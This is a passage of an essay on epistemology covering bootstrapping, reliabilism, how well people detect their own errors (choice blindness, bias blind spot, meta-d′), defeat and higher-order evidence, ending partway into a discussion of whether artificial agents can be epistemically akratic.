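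In 2000 Jonathan Vogel gave a simpler example. Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but she has no idea whether it is. One day it reads "full", so she believes that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. She infers that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this *bootstrapping* and thinks that nobody can gain knowledge in this way.

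Suppose the gauge shows only whether the tank is more or less than half full, and each is true on half the days. Roxanne checks it 100 times. A good gauge is right 99 per cent of the time. A random gauge is right 50 per cent of the time, and so is one stuck at "more than half". The table gives the number of agreements she should expect from different checks, assuming errors are independent except where noted.

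| What she compares the reading with | Good gauge (99%) | Random gauge (50%) | Stuck gauge (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief about the tank, taken from the same reading | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A second dial connected to the same sensor | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same gauge a minute later | 98 | 50 | 100 |
| A perfectly accurate dipstick | 99 | 50 | 50 |
| A dipstick that is right 90% of the time | 89 | 50 | 50 |

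Roxanne's method, shown in the first row, was certain to produce 100 recorded agreements whichever gauge she had. If she began by thinking that a good gauge and a random one were equally likely, she should therefore still think so afterwards. If she used the accurate dipstick, the probability of ten agreements in a row would be about 90 per cent with a good gauge and 0.1 per cent with a random one. After those ten agreements, she could be about 99.9 per cent sure that she did not have the random gauge.

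A reliabilist can point out that if Roxanne's gauge is random, her beliefs about the tank are unjustified, and so is anything she infers from them, including her conclusion about the gauge. But the same useless test still justifies her conclusion when she happens to have a good gauge.

The reliabilist might instead assess the whole procedure as a single process. Checking a source against itself gives the verdict "reliable" whether the source is good or bad, so the procedure is a poor one. That seems right, but each of Roxanne's steps is also a reliable process, and Goldman's two principles imply that a belief is justified if it comes from justified beliefs by reliable steps. The reliabilist needs a reason to assess the whole procedure rather than its individual steps, which is the generality problem again.

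### Who has the problem

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the difficulty affects every theory that allows *basic knowledge*, not only reliabilism. By basic knowledge he means knowledge from a source that the person does not already know to be reliable. Some evidentialists allow it, because they think a person can know something from evidence without first knowing that the evidence is a good sign of the truth. Phenomenal conservatives seem to have a similar problem about justification. If it seems to Norma that a table is red, she can believe that it is red, note that her vision was accurate, and repeat this with 99 other objects.

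Sosa's solution doesn't avoid the problem either. Cohen and James Van Cleve both point out that a person could use Roxanne's method to acquire animal knowledge that her perception is reliable. That knowledge would complete the wider view that reflective knowledge requires, so the same reasoning would give her both kinds of knowledge.

Requiring a person to know that a source is reliable before it can give her any knowledge would prevent this, but it leads back to the regress, because she would need another source to find that out and would first have to know that it was reliable too. Reid thought that people know directly, by common sense, that their faculties are reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems even easier than bootstrapping, like believing a guru because he says he can be trusted. Crispin Wright suggested in 2004 that we are entitled to take perception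 to be reliable without evidence, because inquiry would otherwise be impossible. This gives us a practical reason to trust perception, but a sceptic can accept that and still deny that we have any reason to think perception is reliable.

### Two proposed bans

Other philosophers keep basic knowledge and try to prohibit the bad reasoning. One proposal is to ban *no-lose investigations*, which could never count against the hypothesis they test. Titelbaum discusses Roxanne's case in these terms in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne's test is a clear example because no series of readings could have led her to conclude that the gauge was inaccurate.

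The ban explains well what goes wrong in this case, but its simple form is easy to evade. Suppose Roxanne also reads the gauge again after a minute and would reject it if the two readings differed. Her investigation could now have failed, and with a random gauge it almost certainly would, but a stuck gauge would pass every time. The simple ban also seems to exclude some harmless investigations. If someone sets out to discover whether she exists, nothing she finds could count against her existence, yet she surely knows the answer. A better rule would depend on how likely the test was to expose the particular fault.

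Jonathan Weisberg's 2010 proposal concerns *epistemic feedback*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this occurs when the intermediate conclusions a person draws from her premises make her final conclusion more probable than the premises did. Roxanne's premises are the 100 readings, which give her no evidence about whether the gauge is accurate. Her intermediate conclusions are about how much petrol was in the tank. If she treats those as 100 independent facts and compares them with the readings, the gauge looks practically certain to be accurate, but all of the increase in probability comes from beliefs she copied from the gauge.

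This identifies the mistake more precisely, because it explains why Roxanne seems to have evidence that she doesn't have. It may still rule out too much. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that Weisberg need not reject all such reasoning, and that more modest restrictions would answer the objection to reliabilism.

David Barnett thinks that Roxanne goes wrong earlier, when she believes the gauge about the petrol, because it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything. He thus treats her much as BonJour treats Norman. His view is attractive for a gauge, which she could test with a dipstick, but it is harder to apply to perception or memory, since she has to use them in any test she carries out.

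### A second source

Nozick's tracking condition also explains what is wrong with Roxanne's conclusion, since she would have believed that the gauge was reliable even if it had not been. Goldman replied in 1999 that eyesight may be different. If our eyes erred at random, they would give us many inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. The third row of the table illustrates his point. Roxanne can detect a random gauge by reading it twice, but not a stuck one.

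A faculty's own outputs can reveal some of its faults, but only when combined with knowledge from another source. Two different readings a minute apart show that something is wrong if Roxanne already knows that the petrol level hardly changes in a minute, which she did not learn from the gauge. Even then, she can't tell which reading to reject. Rereading the gauge also won't reveal a fault that affects every reading in the same way. To find that, she needs a second source that does not share the fault.

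The second source can be less reliable than the first and still be a useful check on it. Suppose that Roxanne compares 1,000 readings of the good gauge with the dipstick that is right 90 per cent of the time. The gauge will be wrong about 10 times, and the dipstick will disagree with it on about 9 of those. But the dipstick will also be wrong about 99 of the 990 times the gauge is right. Only 9 of the roughly 108 disagreements will therefore be the gauge's mistakes. The dipstick is good enough to show that the gauge is reliable overall, and it catches most of the gauge's errors. But if Roxanne believed the dipstick whenever the two disagreed, she would be wrong far more often than if she relied on the gauge alone.

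A chicken sexer who looks at a chick again may catch a careless slip, but if its anatomy is confusing, she will probably make the same mistake again. The adult feathers reveal both kinds of mistake, but several weeks too late. A feeling of unease could warn her in time, but only if it responds to something her first judgment missed.

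## How well people detect their own errors

In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith argued that examining one's beliefs is itself a fallible psychological process, and that it often approves the mistakes it is meant to catch. In a passage Smithies quotes in *Reflection On*, Kornblith says that in many cases it is "a route to little more than self-congratulation". He was replying to philosophers, who have often recommended that people examine their beliefs to weed out prejudice, hasty generalisation and wishful thinking.

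A fallible check can still be useful, so Kornblith's argument needs more than the claim that reflection is fallible. Suppose a woman has 1,000 beliefs, of which 100 are false, and reflection leads her to give up 60 of the false ones and 45 of the true ones. She keeps 895 beliefs, of which 40 are false, so her error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 4.5. Now suppose she gives up the same 45 true beliefs but only 5 false ones. She keeps 950 beliefs, of which 95 are false, so her error rate is still 10 per cent, but she probably feels surer because she has checked. Kornblith's argument needs psychological evidence that real reflection is often like the second case, and that trying harder would not help much.

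### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, virtually all denied it.

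In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered simple questions. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share giving the expected answer doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

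Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

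Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgments by asking what would plausibly cause such a judgment, much as they would explain a stranger's. These explanations are right when the real cause is obvious. Nisbett and Wilson admit choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong. But their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the explanations people gave. They discovered the effect of position by accident, while trying to influence shoppers with smells.

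These experiments mostly test whether people have access to the grounds of their answers. The students didn't know why they had thought of Tide, but they were right that it is a detergent. The pendulum solution also worked. Only the shoppers got the question itself wrong, since no pair was better than the others. The evidence that people often can't tell what influenced their answers is strong, but it doesn't show that they can't tell when they are wrong.

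### Swapped choices

Experiments on *choice blindness* seem to show directly that people can miss an error. In the first, people saw 15 pairs of female faces and chose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people detected only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that some gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected.

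However, someone may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested 64 people on a computer, with eight swaps each, and gave them five seconds to look at the picture before they explained their choice. The 41 people in the first experiment chose between colour photographs. They reported 56 per cent of the swaps during the session, but picked out 84 per cent afterwards, when they knew there had been swaps, with few false alarms. Ten of the 41 reported nothing during the session but later picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of those ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

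Thirty of the 41 people mentioned the changes before they were told about them, when the experimenter asked whether they had noticed something special. Once told, people might also have identified some swaps by working out which picture they would have preferred. The other 23 people, who saw black-and-white faces closer to those in the original experiment, did worse, reporting 60 per cent of swaps at the time and missing about a quarter altogether. Their pupils widened even at swaps they never reported, though pupils can respond to things a person has not consciously noticed.

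The 13 per cent figure therefore probably understates how much people notice. But eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choices they hadn't made. A fluent justification is poor evidence of how someone reached a decision, even when they know something is wrong.

### Bias that people see only in others

The best evidence for Kornblith comes from asking people to look for a bias they have just shown. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), 91 Stanford students rated themselves against the average Stanford student on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that an objective measure would rate them lower. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or even too modest.

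Some of those 60 were presumably right. If the average student is the one in the middle, and these 91 were typical of Stanford, at most 45 of them could have been better than average. So at least 34 of the 79 were wrong, and even if all 19 who backed down were among the 34, at least 15 students reviewed a mistaken self-assessment and approved it. The true number may be much higher, but nobody can tell from the ratings which students were mistaken.

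Pronin and her colleagues also asked 24 students to rate how prone they and the average American were to eight biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves an average of 5.3 and the average American 6.8. A second class of 30 rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, but not as less prone to procrastinate, to fear public speaking or to underestimate how long a job will take. People eventually notice these failings, for example when they miss a deadline or their hands shake. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, describes a 2021 replication that found a large gap between self-ratings and ratings of others for biases and a smaller gap for ordinary shortcomings, so vanity may explain some of the effect.

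Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives another explanation. People rely heavily on introspection to judge whether they are biased, but bias tends to work unconsciously, so they find no trace of it and conclude that there isn't any. This is the sort of failure that Kornblith describes, and more careful introspection would not correct it.

### Slips that people catch at once

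People are much better at noticing that they have pressed the wrong key. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* describes an experiment by Rabbitt in which people had to choose quickly among ten responses. They could correct all their errors without being told about them. In a later experiment discussed in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, the average correction took 179 milliseconds. Muscles become active at least 70 milliseconds before a key goes down, so the correction began about 110 milliseconds after the error. According to *Cognitive Control*, some corrections are too fast for people to have prepared them after making the wrong response.

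*Metacognition in human decision-making* explains that electrodes on the scalp also pick up a distinctive signal within 100 milliseconds of such an error, and a second one that peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds after it. So people can detect their own errors without relying on a story they compose about themselves.

But these errors are slips, in which someone does something she didn't intend. She already has the right answer in mind, or soon will, and can compare it with what her finger did. The eighteenth-century physicist had no better theory to compare with Newton's. A chick sexer may notice instantly that she has dropped a chick into a box she didn't intend, yet have no idea when she has misjudged a chick's sex.

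To study how well people detect their own errors of judgment, psychologists usually ask them how sure they are. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, quote an early researcher, Henmon, who found that confidence tends to go together with accuracy but "is not a reliable index of accuracy". They say that later work on memory, perception and decision-making largely supports this.

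### How to measure the ability

An obvious measure is the correlation between being confident and being right, but it can mislead. Suppose two people each answer the same 100 questions, and both have the feelings shown here:

| | Very sure | Fairly sure | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 wrong answers | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose two people have exactly the same information about whether their answers are correct, and an experimenter lets them report only high or low confidence. The cautious one reports high confidence only when she is very sure, and the correlation between her confidence and her accuracy is 0.24. The bolder one also reports high confidence when she is fairly sure, and her correlation is 0.38. The bolder one seems better at detecting her errors, but the correlations differ only because she needs to be less sure before she reports high confidence.

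One remedy is to use the whole confidence scale and measure how often a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This measure is called the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both people in the table score about 0.73, regardless of how confident they sound.

The AUROC still depends on how hard the task is. On an easy task, most errors come from unusually weak evidence and so feel doubtful, while on a hard task nearly every answer feels doubtful, including the correct ones. Psychologists measure how well someone can tell two things apart with d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the typical evidence for each, in units of the random variation in that evidence. A person with no bias towards either answer is right 69 per cent of the time when d′ is 1 and 84 per cent when it is 2. If her confidence makes perfect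 use of her evidence, her AUROC will be about 0.66 in the first case and 0.80 in the second, although she is equally good at judging herself in both.

*Meta-d′*, which Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau developed, corrects for this. It is the d′ that a person with ideal confidence would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Suppose someone is right 84 per cent of the time but has an AUROC of only 0.66. Her d′ is 2 and her meta-d′ is about 1, a ratio of 0.5, so her confidence reflects only half of the evidence behind her answers.

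Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 such measures, including meta-d′ and this ratio. All of them fell, as they should, when he altered some of the data to lower people's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. But many depended strongly on how well people did the task, and most gave rather different results for the same person on different occasions. The measures are therefore better evidence that people in general have some ability to detect their errors than that one person has more of this ability than another.

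The woman in the hatchery would have a high d′ and a meta-d′ of zero, since she is as sure of her mistakes as of her correct judgments. That combination now looks unusual. Most people who can do a perceptual task at all are at least slightly less sure when they get it wrong, so a real chick sexer may well be too.

### Blindsight and anosognosia

Brain damage can produce something closer to the philosophers' cases. In the 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied a man known as D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation and said he could see nothing in much of the left half of his visual field. When they made him guess, he could point to lights there and tell a horizontal line from a vertical one far better than chance, though he thought he was only guessing. Weiskrantz called this *blindsight*.

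Like Norman the clairvoyant, D.B. has a source of information that he doesn't know about. But Norman forms beliefs through his power, while D.B. only guessed. A reliabilist can't call D.B. justified if he has no belief, so his case doesn't show that people can gain knowledge from a source they are unaware of. He would be a better test if he learned to believe his guesses without being told how accurate they were. Some researchers also think that such patients have faint vision and are reluctant to call it seeing. They would then be like the cautious person in the table, who has more information than she is willing to claim.

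In *anosognosia*, a patient fails to notice a serious deficit. After a stroke, someone with a paralysed left arm may insist that she can move it, and may say she is tired when it stays still. She has false beliefs and can't discover the fault, like the deceived Vicki, but she does have plenty of evidence that Vicki lacks, from her motionless arm and her doctors. She just can't use it. We blame BonJour's Maud for ignoring massive evidence, but it would be cruel to blame the patient, who seems to be blameless even though her beliefs are unjustified.

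*The neurological implications of metacognition* describes several ways to assess patients' awareness. Clinicians can compare a patient's rating of her abilities with their own rating of them, or give her a task and see whether she notices her mistakes. The first method tests something like access to one's own reliability, and the second tests error detection. A patient might accept that her memory is poor because her family has told her so, and still be sure of each false memory when she has it.

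### What a strict demand would cost

Even a person with ideal confidence would often fail to detect her own errors. If she has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and makes 1,000 judgments by looking, about 841 will be right and 159 wrong. If she doubts the 242 she is least sure of, she will catch about 92 of her errors, but she will miss the other 67 and doubt 150 judgments that were right. She misses some because the random variation that causes her errors also affects her confidence. A critic might say that a person knows something by looking only if she could tell when beliefs of that kind were wrong. Applied strictly, that demand would deny her knowledge in all 1,000 cases, including the ones where the evidence was overwhelming.

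The critic could ask only that people do better than chance at detecting their own errors. Most people would meet that standard in simple perception and memory, but would often fail it when judging their own fairness or merits. That may seem about right, but a reliabilist can explain it too, because people's opinions of their own fairness and merits are not very reliable. To find out whether error detection matters in its own right, we need people who are nearly always right but can't detect their rare errors, and the shoppers and the Stanford students are not like that.

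Internalists can reply that their view was never meant to rely on the reflection people actually do. Alston wrote that a justified belief is one that *could* survive critical reflection, whether or not anyone has reflected on it. Smithies develops this idea by holding that a belief is justified if it would survive, on its present basis, perfect reflection by an idealised counterpart with the same evidence. A toddler's belief can pass this test even though she can't reflect. Smithies also says that the view escapes Bergmann's dilemma, because nobody has to carry out the endless series of reflections.

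The experiments count against a more ordinary version of the reply, on which a person could find the fault by thinking carefully. The shoppers could not have discovered that position had influenced them, however carefully they thought. Smithies answers that they could still have realised that they had no reason to think the stockings on the right were better. He also mentions experiments in which reflection helped. In one, people solved a puzzle better when they had to give a reason for each move. Kornblith himself, in *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, calls reflecting on one's beliefs "a mixed bag", so the two may not disagree much about the psychology.

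The evidence does not count against Smithies's version, because a standard of ideal reflection does not predict what shoppers or students will do. But the standard loses the appeal that reflection had as a safeguard against error. Smithies accepts that even ideal reflection need not make anyone more reliable, since the victim of a deceiving demon could reflect perfectly and still be wrong about everything around her. He values reflection instead because it allows people to be responsible for what they believe.

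His standard also does not require people to detect their own errors. Once the woman in the hatchery has seen her results, even her mistaken judgments would survive ideal reflection.

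## What warnings and error checks do to a reliable belief

The woman in the hatchery can't find her own mistakes by reflecting, but somebody else might point one out. Suppose a colleague who is usually right looks at a chick she has just called female and says it is male. If she ignores him, most people would say her belief is no longer justified, even if she was right. But she is still as reliable at sexing chicks as she was before he spoke, so a reliabilist who agrees with them has to add something to the theory.

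Goldman meant his condition about other available processes to do this. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, calls it the standard reliabilist account of defeat. On this account, a belief is defeated if and only if the believer has available a reliable or conditionally reliable process that would have led her not to hold the belief if she had used it in addition to the process she did use.

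In Beddor's example, Consuela sees a red vase in good light and believes that it is red. A usually reliable informant then tells her that it is a white vase under a red lamp. She has no reason to distrust him, but she disregards him. He is mistaken, but her belief is still defeated, because she could have believed him, which is generally a reliable thing to do, and she would then have given up her belief. Reliabilists say that the belief has *prima facie* justification, meaning that it would be justified if nothing counted against it.

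Goldman's "available" processes include recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies. They do not include looking for more evidence, because a belief can be justified even if further research would have changed the believer's mind. The condition therefore requires much less than error detection. A person with no check available satisfies it automatically, as the woman in the hatchery does until her colleague speaks.

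### Harry, Clarence and the curator

BonJour's historian Cecil had a crystal ball that would have misled him, and it seemed wrong that he should lose his justification by ignoring it. Beddor gives a similar case in which the alternative process is entirely in the believer's head. Harry sees a tree and believes there is a tree in front of him. He is very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, who was a sceptic in 1975, would have advised in any situation, and he admires Unger so much that he would follow the advice. If Harry had thought about Unger, he would have correctly predicted that Unger would tell him to suspend judgment about the tree, and he would have suspended it. On Goldman's account, the belief is therefore defeated, although Harry hasn't thought about scepticism for years and can see the tree perfectly well.

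A reliabilist might reply that the alternative process has to be about trees rather than Unger. But predicting Unger's advice and then following it can count as a single process, one that results in suspended judgment about trees. To meet the objection that a process that never produces a belief can't be reliable, Beddor replaces Unger with an invented philosopher, Shmunger, who has many true beliefs about mathematics, physics and history and is sceptical only about trees. Imitating her would be a very reliable way of forming beliefs, but it would still lead Harry to give up his belief about the tree.

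The account can also be too lenient. Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening in the autumn, and he believes her. Victor, the head of the department, later tells him that the search has been cancelled. Clarence hates Victor so much that he disbelieves everything Victor says, and no amount of reflection would change this. On this account, Clarence's belief that there will be an opening is undefeated, because no process available to him would have led him to believe Victor. A less prejudiced man who ignored Victor out of carelessness would have lost his justification, so Clarence seems to benefit from being unable to believe Victor.

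Beddor later decided that reliabilists could deal with this case by asking what a process is *disposed* to do. Clarence generally tends to believe what people tell him, but his hatred of Victor blocks this tendency when Victor is speaking, as packing material might stop a fragile glass from breaking. This is plausible for Clarence, who has only one enemy, but less so for the stroke patient who can't take in any evidence that her arm is paralysed, since she may have no working process of the right kind to begin with.

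Jack Lyons noticed in 2009 that the account has trouble when something defeats the defeater. In Beddor's (2026) version, from *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, a museum employee tells a visitor that a red sculpture is really white, and the curator then tells her that the employee is thinking of a different exhibit. The visitor seems entitled to trust her eyes again. But believing the employee is still a generally reliable process, and she could use it if she ignored the curator. Because the condition requires only *some* available process that would have changed her mind, on this account her belief remains defeated however good her reasons for rejecting the employee's remark.

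In *Reasons for Reliabilism*, Beddor uses an example to develop another difficulty, which Fumerton raised in 1988. Suppose that Lori believes for no good reason that red lights are shining on a wall, and goes on believing that the wall is red. If she had reasoned from her belief about the lights, she would have stopped believing that the wall is red. Yet it seems that she should give up her belief about the lights instead. We could say that only justified beliefs can defeat others, but that would be circular, because we were using defeat to explain justification. Some philosophers avoid the circle by accepting that unjustified beliefs can defeat justified ones, and therefore that Lori's belief about the wall is unjustified.

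### Changing the process or adding evidence

Some reliabilists think they don't need a separate condition about defeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jan Constantin and Jennifer Nagel for versions of the idea that a warning changes the process behind the belief. Consuela was at first just using her eyes, but after the informant spoke she was using her eyes while disregarding testimony that they were misleading her. If such testimony is right nine times in ten, only about one in ten of the beliefs people keep this way will be true, so her belief is unjustified on Goldman's original principles.

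This gives the right answer for Consuela, and it also lets the strength of the warning matter. If warnings of a certain kind are right only one time in 20, someone who ignores them will still be right 95 per cent of the time. But the repair works only if the description of the process includes the warning. Ordinary people would probably say that Consuela *saw* that the vase was red, which doesn't mention it. And if we include only what actually influenced her belief, and she dismissed the informant at once, we may have to leave his warning out. *Defeaters and the generality problem* (2021) argues that the problem of defeat is a special case of the generality problem. If so, reliabilists have one problem fewer, but they still haven't solved the generality problem.

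Suppose also that the museum, as a prank unknown to visitors, has told its staff to give this warning only about vases that are red. Looking at a vase there and ignoring the warning is then a perfectly reliable process. Consuela has the same reason to doubt her eyes as before, but if we judge the process by how it works in the museum, her belief is justified. She is like Norman the clairvoyant in that her process is reliable but she has no reason to believe it is.

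Another approach adds evidence to the theory. Emelia Miller requires both that a reliable process produce the belief and that the person's total evidence support it. Consuela's belief fails the evidence requirement once she hears the informant. The visitor's belief meets it again after she hears the curator, and Harry's meets it throughout, because an unused ability to predict Unger is not evidence about trees. However, Goldman wanted to explain justification without using notions such as evidence, so a reliabilist who adopts this theory still has to say what it is to have evidence.

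Beddor tries to do this by treating a mental state as a reason for a belief if some reliable process available to the person is disposed to produce that belief from that state. Hearing the informant is a reason to believe that the vase is white, because trusting testimony is a reliable process that would produce that belief. A belief is defeated when the person has a good enough reason to think that it is false, or that her grounds don't support it, and nothing defeats that reason in turn. Consuela doesn't have to realise that the informant has given her a good reason, so the account remains externalist and, like Goldman's, doesn't require access to reliability.

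If evidence can defeat beliefs, reliabilists can also return to Goldman's suggestion that Norman has evidence against his power, because a clairvoyant adult would surely have noticed some sign of it. Beddor tests this by imagining Norman as a baby who believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen and has had no time to look for signs of his power. Beddor thinks that the baby's belief is justified, and that adult Norman's is at least less justified than the baby's. People who agree may have objected to adult Norman's belief because he disregards evidence, not because he lacks a reason to trust his power. Those who find the baby's belief just as baseless will not be persuaded.

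### What an error check adds

A check can also be part of how someone ordinarily forms beliefs. Suppose that a share *r* of a person's first judgments are true. Her check flags a share *d* of the false ones and a share *f* of the true ones, and she believes only what it leaves unflagged. Of all her judgments, a share r(1 − f) are true and unflagged, and a share (1 − r)(1 − d) are false and unflagged. The share of her unflagged beliefs that are true is therefore

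r(1 − f) / [r(1 − f) + (1 − r)(1 − d)].

If 90 per cent of her first judgments are true, then 900 in every 1,000 are true and 100 are false. If she doubts 5 per cent of the true ones and half of the false ones, she keeps 855 true beliefs and 50 false ones, so about 94.5 per cent of the beliefs she keeps are true. The check makes her more reliable only if *d*, the share of false judgments she doubts, is greater than *f*, the share of true judgments she doubts. If they are equal, she stays at 90 per cent.

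| First judgments true | False ones flagged | True ones flagged | Unflagged that are true | Flagged that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 94.5% | 47% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 5% | 50% | 83% | 99% |
| 98% | 50% | 5% | 98.9% | 83% |

The last row shows what would happen if the woman in the hatchery acquired the same check. It would flag 59 of the 1,000 judgments she makes each hour, and 49 of those 59 would be correct. The more accurate she is without the check, the larger the share of its flags that are false alarms.

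Consider two other sorters, Hana and Ruth. Hana has the check in the first row and sets aside any chick that makes her uneasy. In 1,000 chicks, she sorts 855 correctly, gets 50 wrong and leaves 95 undecided. Ruth never feels uneasy, and she sorts 945 correctly and gets 55 wrong. About 94.5 per cent of each sorter's settled beliefs are true, so a reliabilist who counts Hana's unease as part of her process has no reason to say that her settled beliefs are better justified than Ruth's. Ruth also ends up with 90 more true beliefs, though with 5 more false ones.

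An internalist can't say that Hana has a better reason than Ruth to think her process is a good one. If neither woman has seen her results, neither has much reason to trust her judgment, and Hana has no idea whether her unease means anything. If both have seen them, each can cite the same figure, 94.5 per cent, in defence of her next belief. BonJour wanted people to reflect critically on their beliefs, and Hana does something like this when she stops over a chick, but Ruth hasn't ignored any doubts, because she never has any.

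An internalist might answer that Hana comes closer to what Lehrer and Cohen ask of a knower, since she has some ability to estimate when she is probably wrong. She does, but an internalist can't make this ability part of justification, because Norma and Vicki had exactly the same doubts and only Norma's picked out her mistakes. He can still praise Hana for taking her doubts seriously. This is a good and useful habit, since she can pass the 95 doubtful chicks to a colleague. But it is hard to see why Ruth's belief about an ordinary chick should fall short of knowledge because Ruth lacks this habit.

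Suppose Hana stops heeding her unease and gives a verdict on every chick. On Goldman's account, her 95 doubtful beliefs may now be defeated, since heeding the unease would have led her to drop them. Ruth can't have any beliefs defeated in this way, so someone can lose justification by acquiring a check and not using it. That seems fair to Hana, whose doubtful beliefs are true less than half the time, but less fair to the woman in the hatchery, whose doubtful beliefs would be true 83 per cent of the time. It is also unclear whether the woman's check even counts as a reliable process. If it amounts to judging that a chick is in the wrong box, it is right only 10 times in 59. If it only suspends judgment, it never produces a false belief, but neither did Harry's imitation of Unger.

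### Warnings about one's own reasoning

Consuela's informant warned her about the lighting, but other warnings are about the believer's own thinking. Philosophers call these *higher-order evidence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a standard example: Aisha is flying an unpressurised aeroplane and wondering whether she has enough fuel. Suppose she correctly works out that she does, then learns that a lack of oxygen at her altitude often impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. Her reasoning was faultless, so the warning is misleading, but she has no way of knowing this.

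If Aisha keeps her belief while accepting that it is unjustified, she is in a state philosophers call *epistemic akrasia*. Agolli (2026) points out in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that a rule against this state doesn't settle which attitude she should give up. She could satisfy the rule by dropping either her belief about the fuel or her judgment that the belief is unjustified.

David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz think that Aisha must give up her belief about the fuel. If she could keep it, she could argue that she has enough fuel, that her evidence doesn't support this, and therefore that her evidence happens to be misleading today. She could dismiss any warning this way by relying on the reasoning it calls into question, much as Roxanne relied on her petrol gauge to conclude that the gauge was reliable. Christensen's principle of *Independence* is meant to prevent this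 by requiring a person to assess a challenge to her belief without relying on the reasoning that led to it.

In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) replies that a theory on which such warnings defeat beliefs needs two tiers of rules. The first tells people what to believe on their evidence, and the second tells them what to do on learning that they may have broken the first. Aisha has followed the rules for fuel calculations perfectly, but she has misleading evidence that she hasn't. Skipper summarises the argument in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*: such a theory seems to have no satisfactory way to avoid dilemmas, in which a person does something wrong whatever she believes. Skipper and Earl Conee both reject this conclusion. In *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Conee says that some theories of higher-order defeat escape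 Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument, and that another of her arguments relies on an assumption that can't be justified.

Michael Titelbaum takes the opposite view to Christensen's, arguing that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. Since Aisha's figures do support her belief, concluding otherwise would be irrational, so she must reject the warning. This keeps her beliefs consistent with each other and with the fuel figures. But a pilot who was short of oxygen and had got the calculation wrong would feel just as sure as Aisha does, and would very likely think that Titelbaum's advice applied to her.

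Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson hold that the figures can still justify Aisha's belief that she has enough fuel, even while the warning justifies her in judging that belief unjustified. It sounds odd to say "I have enough fuel, but I have no right to think so". Still, a reliabilist should find the view attractive, because a misleading warning doesn't change how Aisha reached the belief or how reliable that method is. But it is hard to limit the view to Aisha's case, because someone could say the same of Consuela. *Reliabilism and Defeat* reports that philosophers have tended to reject reliabilism, seriously modify it, or conclude that defeat is impossible or rarer than people think.

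### Being sensitive to an error one has missed

Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that something is wrong with a person who keeps her belief despite such a warning, even if the belief is still justified. In a 2021 paper that Agolli discusses, she traces the fault to the person's dispositions. Someone who ignores a credible warning shows a tendency to ignore credible warnings, and because they are usually right, that tendency will usually leave her with bad beliefs. A tendency to heed such warnings would do better. We can therefore criticise the person's tendency even if she was lucky on this occasion.

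A disposition to give up a belief only when the warning against it was accurate would be better still. Lasonen-Aarnio says that such a disposition is "not normally humanly feasible". She compares it with being disposed to double-check one's climbing equipment only after making a mistake with it. A climber like that would have to be sensitive to an error she had failed to detect, and often the same lapse would have caused the error and made her miss it.

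This seems right about perfect sensitivity. But the experiments on confidence suggest that people are often slightly sensitive to errors they haven't identified, since they tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. A partial ability may do better than always deferring to warnings. Agolli therefore argues that the case for always deferring needs a stronger premise than Lasonen-Aarnio's, namely that no available disposition separates accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better. Nobody has shown this for people either, and an ability that works on simple judgments may fail when people are told their reasoning is faulty.

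Agolli thinks the premise can fail for artificial agents, because information about an error can be in a system in three different ways:

- The system *contains* the information if someone who examined its internal states could recover it.
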